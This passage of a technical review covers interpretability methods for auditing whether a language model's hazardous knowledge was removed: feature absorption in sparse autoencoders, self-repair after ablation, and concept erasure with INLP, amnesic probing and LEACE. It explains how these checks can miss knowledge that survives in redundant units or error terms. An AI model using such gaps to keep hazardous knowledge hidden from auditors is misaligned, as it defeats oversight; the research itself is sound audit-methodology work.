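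In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries eventually arrive at a complete list of basic features. One test moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some only replaced latents the smaller dictionary already had, but others added information. Adding all of the latter reduced the smaller dictionary's error by about 10%, which showed that it was incomplete. A second test trained another autoencoder on the decoder directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary. This autoencoder had 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variation in those directions, using about four latents for each. Similar work broke an "Einstein" latent down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

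These tests do not show which of the divisions, if any, the network uses. Shi and colleagues point out that the second test analysed decoder directions and did not intervene on the model. Retraining from a different random start also produces a slightly different list of latents. With two dictionaries of 3,072 latents each, Leask found a close match in the second for 94% of the latents in the first. An auditor who counts the latents a concept occupies is partly measuring a choice made when training the dictionary.

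### General latents with gaps

In the punctuation example, every mark had its own latent. If the text also contains exclamation marks and the dictionary has no latent for them, a general punctuation latent is still useful. But the penalty is lower if that latent stays inactive at commas and the comma latent also supplies the punctuation direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this feature absorption.

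They prove that it lowers the penalty in a simple case. A child feature occurs only together with its parent, and both have strength 1. Let P_both be the probability that both are present and P_parent the probability that the parent is present alone. Let δ be the fraction of the parent's contribution that the child's latent takes over. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, and the average penalty is

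P_both · (2 − δ) + P_parent

which is smallest when δ is 1. If the parent is present 25% of the time and the child 5%, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the child's decoder direction to be longer than 1. With its length fixed at 1, the penalty would still fall, to about 0.27.

Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on data with these frequencies, and it did learn the absorbing solution. When they let the child appear without its parent in 5% of cases, absorption became partial, and the parent's latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. The features in these experiments were at right angles to each other and didn't outnumber the dimensions, so absorption doesn't require superposition.

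Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for the Gemma 2 models. The task was to name the first letter of a word, which is a convenient test because the right answer is always clear. Some splitting was harmless, as when one dictionary had separate latents for words starting with uppercase and lowercase L.

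Another dictionary had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It activated on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe direction for S, about a fifth of the S latent's. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

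Ablation confirmed that the "short" latent affected the model's letter scores through the S direction it contained. Chanin and colleagues measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Shi and colleagues report that ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the "short" latent before ablating it.

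Chanin and colleagues then measured how often absorption happened. They counted a word as a case if the probe recognised its first letter, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and a single other latent clearly had the largest ablation effect. Average rates reached about 0.35, and they were higher in larger dictionaries and in dictionaries with fewer active latents. The true rate may be higher, because the count excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents together replace the main ones. But Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and, as Shi and colleagues note, gave no estimate of false positives. Absorption also appeared in autoencoders for small Qwen and Llama models, so it isn't limited to Gemma Scope.

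### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to protect general latents. Their autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations several times, first with a small group of latents, then with larger groups that include the earlier ones. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

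L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the chosen group sizes m

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (A standard auxiliary term is omitted here.) The name comes from Russian nesting dolls.

This helps in the punctuation example. If the smallest group has one latent, a general punctuation latent leaves an average error of 0.5, while a comma latent would leave at least 0.75 because it reconstructs question marks badly. The general latent therefore takes the first place, and later latents can add the difference between commas and question marks.

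Bussmann and colleagues compared feature dictionaries of different sizes on a small model that writes children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had a general latent for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the name Lily. In a standard dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to Lily, which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a general latent without such gaps and separate latents for names.

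The dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have 65,536 latents, with groups starting at 2,048. The table compares them with a standard design when about 40 latents are active per token.

| Measure | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka dictionaries reconstruct activations slightly less accurately and take about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues ablated the latents for one class of text and checked whether a classifier for that class failed while classifiers for other classes kept working. Matryoshka dictionaries did clearly better than the alternatives on this test. On most measures, they held steady or improved as they grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, while other designs often got worse.

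Much of the splitting in standard dictionaries therefore comes from how people train them. But the new objective imposes a hierarchy in advance, and Shi and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the model uses the same hierarchy. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant or combine several concepts, and that the useful ones may differ between training runs. They trained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents seven times, each time carrying forward the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected after both of the last two rounds.

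### What ablating a latent leaves in place

An autoencoder divides the activation vector h into the contributions of its latents, a constant and an error:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n + b + e

Here f_i is the activation of latent i, d_i is its decoder direction, b is the constant, and e is the part the dictionary does not reconstruct. Ablating latent i removes f_i d_i and leaves the other terms unchanged.

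Suppose an auditor finds a latent labelled "nerve agents", and a narrower latent for sarin has absorbed part of its role. On a text about sarin, the general latent is already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing, even if the model is fully using what it knows about nerve agents. Ablating the S latent on the word "short" would likewise have no effect.

Checking that a latent points in the right direction doesn't ensure that it activates when its feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bal (2026) with artificial data, where the true features were known. Of the 22 features matched by a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.90, 2 had a matching latent that never activated when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, that number rose to as many as 17.

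An auditor who wanted to ablate every latent containing some of the concept's direction would have trouble identifying them, because absorbing latents may be only weakly aligned with that direction. Chanin and colleagues counted latents with cosines as low as 0.025 as absorbing. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If decoder directions were random, nearly 2,000 of the 16,000 latents in the smaller dictionaries would pass that threshold by chance. Chanin and colleagues could identify the right latent because ablating it spoiled the model's answer, but an auditor can't use that test on an unlearned model that already answers badly. Ablating all the candidates would remove much more than the concept, since the "short" latent, for example, also carries the meaning of the word.

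Even ablating every latent in the dictionary would leave the error e, which can be large. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, dictionaries of up to 33.5 million latents explained at least 65% of the variance in one layer's activations, so as much as 35% remained unexplained. Larger dictionaries help only up to a point. Shi and colleagues quote a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share for a dictionary of n latents is

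0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. It never falls below 18.6%, although that limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested.

The share of variance left in an autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't measure how much of a given concept the error contains, because a small part of the activations can have a large effect on behaviour. Hazardous knowledge may be especially likely to end up in the error. Autoencoders recovered frequent features better than rare ones in tests on artificial data, and specialised facts about weapons are rare in ordinary text.

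If an auditor keeps the error, the concept may survive inside it. Discarding the error and running the model on the reconstruction alone avoids this, but the model may then fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the concept. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model they studied.

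## How the rest of a network responds when a unit is ablated

An ablation measures a unit's own contribution only if the rest of the network behaves as before. Strictly speaking, it can't, because later layers compute on the altered residual stream. The size of their response matters for an audit, as does whether it hides the loss. In language models, the response often hides a good part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, in which other components change their contributions and offset some of the ablation's effect.

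### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The earliest well-studied case is in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. A few attention heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. When the experimenters ablated them, other heads that normally don't copy the name, called backup name movers, began to do so. The model also has negative name movers, which lower the score of the same name.

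Backup heads are hard to find by ablating heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 of the model's 144 heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model. This ranking identified eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew after the three main name movers were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. This second method is essentially what Mueller suggested for preemption, and it requires already knowing the name movers.

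McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, with seven billion parameters. They ablated whole attention layers while the model recalled facts, such as which sport a person plays, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities). The total effect is how far that logit falls after the ablation, once later layers have responded. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output.

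After the ablation, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before, and later MLPs that normally lower that logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was roughly proportional to the loss. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout, the obvious explanation, did not cause the compensation.

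### Self-repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

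Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, and whatever is left counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except this step,

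Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other part of the network has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate this effect at around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Another part of self-repair comes from later neurons that subtract some of what a head adds, and subtract less when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the strongest such neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. The neurons that did this varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Given this variety, Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

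They were not very worried about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair shrinks their measured effects. Self-repair is a bigger problem for an auditor of an unlearned model, because the effects to look for may be small even before it shrinks them.

### Compensation as a standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, some later units constantly counteract a signal in proportion to its strength, so ablating the signal also removes this effect.

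Suppose a core neuron adds 2 to the score for the right answer and other parts of the network add 1. A later neuron subtracts the sum of 0.5 and 0.6 times the amount the core neuron adds.

| Ablated | Core neuron | Later neuron | Other parts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −1.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Core neuron | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Later neuron | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

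Ablating the core neuron removes a contribution of 2, but the score falls by only 0.8. The later neuron seems to have offset the other 1.2, although it follows the same rule in every row where it is active.

A full deletion can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it gives only a before and an after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal by degrees. Their models judged whether statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner with the opposite answer that differed only in the fact it asserted. Let a be a neuron's activation on the statement shown to the model and a′ its activation on the partner. With m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a, replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

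λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At a dose of 1, the neuron keeps its normal activation. At 0, its activation is halfway between its normal values for the two statements, so it is the same for both. At −1, the neuron has the activation it would normally have for the partner statement.

The experimenters first identified the core neurons, those that mattered most for the verdict. They found one in Llama-3-8B and two in each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Setting these neurons to a dose of −1, which reverses their signal, reduced the margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 52.7% to 56.6%. That is a large reduction for one or two neurons, but merely removing the signal would presumably reduce the margin less.

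They then studied 81 later directions, most of them single MLP neurons. They had picked these from the weights alone, because each one's output raises or lowers the scores of words to do with truth or falsehood. A direction's contribution E is the amount of margin lost when the experimenters give it the activation it would have on the partner statement. With the core neurons held at dose λ, the proposed law is

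E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ measures how strongly their signal acts through the later direction. The direction is a counterweight that works against the core neurons if γ is negative, and a relay that passes their signal on if γ is positive.

One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B has an own term of −0.393 and a γ of −0.398. At the normal dose of 1, the law gives its contribution to the margin as −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.79. At a dose of 0, the contribution is only −0.39. An experimenter who saw only these two results would conclude that the neuron had compensated for the missing signal by 0.4. At a dose of −1, its contribution is about zero, and with larger reversals it supports the right verdict. It still opposes the core neurons, because they now favour the wrong verdict.

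Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though the ratio partly reflects how Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. At a dose of −1, a single counterweight neuron in Gemma-2-9B restored 17% of the margin lost on true statements and 25% of that lost on false ones.

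The law also held for much of the name task in GPT-2 small. Two name movers served as the core, and ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond to them. Seven of those ten followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of the seven were backup name movers. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope.

### Counterweights or spare copies?

Which account is right matters for an audit. A backup that switches on can produce a null result even though the model was relying on the ablated unit. A counterweight can do so only if it cancels the unit's entire contribution, in which case the unit had no net effect on the output before the ablation. The concept may still be in the network in both cases, but only the backup would be a second working copy.

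The evidence for standing opposition is good in the cases Ahmad and colleagues tested, but it doesn't settle the question. The test that 68 directions passed was whether the slope differs from zero, not whether the response is linear. A curve through the same three points predicted the extra doses better than the line did, although the curvature was small. The results are also averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements per model. If a neuron switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each statement, its average response could still look like a smooth slope.

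Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out units that are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. Two of GPT-2 small's backup name movers had slopes indistinguishable from zero, so the law doesn't explain their behaviour. Rushing and Nanda also report that backup name movers copy names in other text. The backups start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. This suggests that several heads can copy names, and that the later ones usually don't because an earlier head already has. If so, GPT-2 small has spare capacity for copying names, whether or not its backups also act as counterweights.

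The role of normalisation also depends on the experiment. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues examined for its effect. But they replaced one activation with another, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream as deletion usually does, so their figure doesn't contradict the earlier 30%. They also studied only short answers to narrow questions, and they leave open whether counterweights explain why unlearned behaviour partly returns.

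### Why the replacement value changes the result

We can also use the dose scale to compare the standard kinds of ablation. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement, 1 on its false partner, and 2.2 on average over a reference set.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |
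| Mean | 2.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Resample from another true statement | 2.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Resample from another false statement | 0.9 | −1.1 | 1.1 |

Here, zero ablation doubles the size of the signal on both statements and also reverses it on the true one. It would remove the signal only if zero lay midway between the neuron's two activations.

Mean ablation comes much closer to a dose of 0, but not for every pair. If the two activations were 2.1 and 1.9 instead of 3 and 1, the same mean of 2.2 would be a dose of 2 on the true statement. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. For the two name movers in GPT-2 small, the typical dose was close to 0, but 40% of the pairs fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for one head and 8% for the other. Outside that range, the ablated activation no longer lies between the pair's own two activations, and the straight-line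 law stops holding. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements has a roughly equal chance of leaving the signal alone or reversing it. Some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair could therefore come from the ablations themselves.

Zero ablation disturbs normalisation more than mean or resample ablation does. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation reduced the normalisation divisor on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. For another head, where only normalisation could compensate for the ablation, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping to predict that token. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

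The choice of replacement value affects which sets of units look sufficient. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that models pruned for a single task had to keep more parts under zero ablation than under mean ablation to perform well, probably because zeroing an irrelevant part can still disrupt a later part that the task needs. An auditor could therefore get a longer or shorter list of "necessary" units from the same network by changing only the replacement value.

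### A model that works the concept out again

In some architectures, the model can recover from an ablation by running the same layers again. Ouro-2.6B is a looped transformer, which passes the residual stream through the same 48 layers four times. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) took questions that the model answered correctly and projected out the direction of a concept in each question. They calculate a word's direction from how small changes in the stream affect that word's score later on. When they projected it out in loops 2 to 4, 71% of the answers were still correct, compared with all 42 when they did so only in loop 2.

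The later loops apparently recomputed the concept from the rest of the text. Wang and Reid observed this in a related experiment, in which they replaced one concept with another in loop 2 and tracked the trials where the final answer stayed the same. At the end of loop 2, the answer implied by the new concept had a median rank of 7 among all tokens. By the end of loop 4, its median rank had worsened to 44, and the original answer ranked first again.

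A wider ablation in loop 2, by contrast, left only 6 of the 42 answers intact. At each layer and position, the experimenters removed the ten directions that together best reconstructed the model's state. Removing ten directions that belonged to random words left 87–97% of answers intact across the models tested, so the number of directions removed doesn't by itself explain the damage.

The single direction belonged to one named concept, but the experimenters chose the ten for how well they reconstructed the state as a whole, so the ten may have included other concepts or even the answer itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the concept occupied ten directions, only that finding no effect from a narrow ablation doesn't limit how large an effect a wider one at the same place could have. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, which kept 72% of its answers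 with one direction removed and 64% with ten.

### Ablating a concept at several depths

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found that ablating a concept in more places can remove less of it. For each concept, Henry collected about 250 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. The concept's direction at each layer is the difference between the average activations on the two groups of sentences. This direction changes considerably between layers, so Henry divided the layers into regions and took one ablation site from each. Most concepts had more than one site.

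Henry tried every combination of sites for 42 cases, each a concept in one of three models. For each combination, Henry projected out at every chosen site the direction found there in the intact model, then measured how well the two groups of sentences were still separated at the final layer.

| Model | Change in suppression, all sites compared with the best single site | Cases where all sites did better |
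|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.103 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.089 | 0 of 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.061 | 13 of 16 |

In two of the three models, ablating every site always suppressed the concept less than ablating the best one alone. One possible reason is that other parts of the network compensated. Another is that an early ablation shifts the activations at later sites, so a direction estimated in the intact model may no longer represent the concept there. Henry can't distinguish between these explanations. Refitting the direction after each ablation would help, and the next section describes experiments that refit probes in this way.

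The best single site was the deepest one in 40 of the 42 cases. This would be expected if the model can rebuild the separation in later layers, because the deepest site leaves the fewest layers for doing so. Ablating a single site still suppressed the separation only partially. In a broader comparison, ablating GPT-2 small at the sites the method selected increased the final separation for 12 of 17 concepts. All these figures describe activations, and Henry did not test whether the models' answers changed.

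### What this does to reasoning about sets

Removing more units can restore a behaviour, as it did in Khemais's recall network. One possible cause is a counterweight. Suppose the model in the earlier core neuron example answers correctly whenever the score is above 0.7. Ablating the core neuron lowers the score to 0.5, and the model fails. Ablating the later neuron as well brings the score back to 1.0, and the model succeeds. The rule about minimal sufficient sets therefore doesn't apply to a network like this.

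An auditor also can't work out the effect of ablating a set of units by adding up the effects of ablating each one. In the same example, ablating the core neuron changes the score by −0.8 and ablating the later neuron changes it by +1.7. These effects add up to +0.9, but ablating both neurons changes the score by −0.3. In a real network, Mistral-7B, Ahmad and colleagues found that mild disturbances to both core neurons moved the counterweights by more than the sum of the separate effects, while stronger disturbances moved them by less.

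To learn what a set of units does, an auditor therefore has to ablate them all together, and the result holds only for the replacement value used. Henry could test every combination only because each concept had a handful of sites, whereas a single layer can have thousands of neurons.

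## Ablating directions and subspaces in place of units

Projecting out a direction acts on every neuron that contributes to it, so an experimenter doesn't have to find the right group of neurons first. In the earlier example of 100 weak neurons, each neuron is 0.3 more active on texts about nerve agents, so the difference between the two kinds of text lies along the direction that gives all 100 neurons equal weight. Projecting out this direction reduces the separation from 3.00 to zero, whereas ablating one neuron only reduced it to 2.98.

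*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compared ablating units with ablating directions in a language model with 125 million parameters. One unit in the first feed-forward (MLP) layer separates common function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". Ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, the unit of loss for natural logarithms. Oskin then projected the direction for the same distinction out of the layer's output, which harmed the model's predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a second feature, which marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

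Oskin concludes that ablating single units in a redundant network systematically understates how much its features matter. The ratios need careful interpretation, because removing one random direction out of 768 does very little damage, and a large multiple of that can still be small. The model also has an unusual design, but the hundred-neuron example shows why the same gap should appear in ordinary networks.

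### Why a probe's own direction is a poor target

Experimenters who ablate a direction usually choose the one that a probe reads. Jiang tested whether deleting that direction removes the concept. Most of the experiments used networks with four layers of 128 dimensions. As they read a sequence, the networks had to track parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even), the combined effect of a series of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. The networks included transformers, older recurrent designs and Mamba, a newer design that carries a running state from token to token.

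Jiang trained a probe at one layer, projected out its direction, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. For a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. For a Mamba network on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. A probe for a quantity with more than two values uses several directions, and projecting out all of them made no difference either.

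For example, suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model fails its task if the rest of the network uses the first coordinate, but is unaffected if it uses the second. The layer still holds y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs y. On the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

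In the earlier network with two copies of a neuron, removing one well-chosen direction would be enough to erase the concept. Projecting out (0.71, 0.71) turns (y, y) into (0, 0). But a probe is trained to find any direction that predicts the concept, and removing that direction may not erase the concept.

### Iterative nullspace projection

One remedy is to keep deleting directions until new probes fail. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this method as iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It has three steps:

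1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, which means removing every direction it reads.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest answer.

If a classifier has weights W and the projection is P, then W(Px) = 0 for every activation vector x. Each discarded classifier is therefore useless on any input, including untested ones. The broader claim that no linear classifier can detect the concept has weaker support, because it rests on the last classifier having failed on the available data.

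### Amnesic probing

INLP edits activations but doesn't measure whether the model was using what it removed. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) added that measurement in *Amnesic Probing*. They check that a probe can read a property, then remove the property with INLP and let the rest of the model run on the edited activations. As a control, they repeat the run with the same number of random directions removed instead. In a second control, they supply the property's true value as an extra input and retrain the later layers. If performance recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop.

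Elazar and colleagues tried this on the last hidden layer of BERT, an early language model. BERT originally predicted about 94% of words correctly in this set-up.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
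| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing the most common answer. Removing this information did no harm, so the model was apparently not using it at that layer. The model did appear to use part of speech, since removing random directions instead did much less damage and supplying the true value restored performance. The dependency result is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random ones did almost as much damage.

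Amnesic probing guarantees no more than the eraser it uses. If INLP stops too early, the model may still be using what remains of the concept, and if it removes too much, the damage may come from losing other information.

Jiang applied the same procedure to the sequence tasks and reports each loss as a share of the accuracy above chance. If a model scores 98% where guessing scores 50%, a loss of 0.71 lowers its score to about 64%. On parity and permutations, deleting a single direction had caused a loss of at most 0.049 in the small networks. Deleting the whole subspace caused a loss of between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while deleting random subspaces of equal size caused a loss of at most 0.039.

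Two pretrained models, fine-tuned on parity, gave a similar result. Removing the subspace lowered performance by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while removing random subspaces of equal size lowered it by 0.024 and 0.013. Deleting only the probe's direction had lowered this Mamba model's performance by 0.02%. From that test alone, an experimenter would have concluded that the model hardly used a quantity on which most of its performance depended.

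Erasure was incomplete in most runs on the pretrained models. Jiang removed up to 256 of 768 directions, and only 4 of the 16 runs on parity and brackets reached chance. The losses also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. On brackets, removing 256 random directions caused a loss of 0.418 in Pythia, so the comparison on that task is much less informative.

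### LEACE

INLP often removes many more directions than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection worked about as well against linear probes as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less. Its main method, mean projection, removes the direction between the average activation when the concept is present and the average when it is absent.

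*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because a linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. With a convex loss, such as those usually used to train probes, variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss. So if all the class means coincide, the best a linear probe can do is give the same answer every time.

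Many edits make the means equal. LEACE (short for least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

LEACE first subtracts the overall mean μ and multiplies by W, which "whitens" the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then uses P to extract the part that varies with the concept, undoes the whitening with W⁺, and subtracts the result from the original vector. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes only one direction.

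A small example shows how the methods differ. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables. The concept is present when S is positive, and a layer has two neurons with activations (S + N, N). INLP's first classifier subtracts the second activation from the first, which gives S exactly. Projecting out its direction, (1, −1), leaves a multiple of S + 2N, which a new classifier can still use to predict the concept better than chance.

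| Method | Activations afterwards | Mean squared change | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (S/2 + N, S/2 + N) | 0.5 | 65% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| Mean projection | (0, N) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (N, N) | 1 | 50% |

INLP has to delete everything in the layer before the second probe fails. Mean projection succeeds in one step but also deletes N from the first neuron, while LEACE removes only S. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting the mean-difference direction is the same as LEACE when the activations are centred and whitened, which they are not here.

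*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of construction to show that the number of INLP rounds is not a property of the concept. One round would be enough if the neurons had activations (S, N) instead, even though either version can be converted into the other without losing information. Ravfogel and colleagues had written that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions in a set of word vectors. An auditor shouldn't take such a count as a measure of how widely a network spreads a concept.

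The choice of erasure method matters in trained language models too. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to remove the signal of whether a model's answer is correct. RLACE, which learns a projection trained against a classifier, reduced detection to an AUROC of about 0.5 in five models. INLP still left an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.75 after 32 rounds.

*LEACE* also repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left part of speech partly readable, while LEACE removed 17. INLP affected word prediction most when applied at layer 6, but LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11. Some of the damage in earlier amnesic experiments may therefore have come from INLP removing more dimensions than necessary.

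### What a linear eraser can leave behind

Classes with the same mean can still differ. Suppose a layer has two neurons, half of all inputs contain the concept, and the two activation vectors listed for each case are equally common.

| Concept | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | (0, 1) or (0, −1) | (1, 1) or (1, −1) |
| Present | (2, 3) or (2, −3) | (1, 3) or (1, −3) |

The class means are (0, 0) and (2, 0) at first. LEACE sets the first activation to its overall average, 1, so both means become (1, 0), and a linear probe trained on the result can only guess. The size of the second activation still gives the concept away, though. Two neurons in the next layer could read it from that activation, h₂, by computing

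ReLU(h₂ − 2) + ReLU(−h₂ − 2)

This equals 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Even a hand-set cut-off, predicting that the concept is present whenever h₂ exceeds 2, would be right 75% of the time. LEACE's guarantee is about the expected loss that probes minimise in training, so it doesn't rule out every useful cut-off.

Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same problem in real data. INLP cut the accuracy of a linear classifier for gender in word vectors from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still scored 85.0%. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. This may have happened in one of Jiang's small Mamba networks. After INLP removed 23 directions from its last layer, a new linear probe for parity scored 0.514, close to chance, but the network still solved the task.

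The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser, as He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out. On new texts the class means may differ again. They can also differ within a subgroup of the original data. Suppose that 80% of hazardous texts but only 20% of harmless ones concern chemistry, and that one activation has these averages after erasure:

| Texts | Hazardous | Harmless |
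|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | −2 | −5 |
| Other subjects | 3 | 0 |
| All | −1 | −1 |

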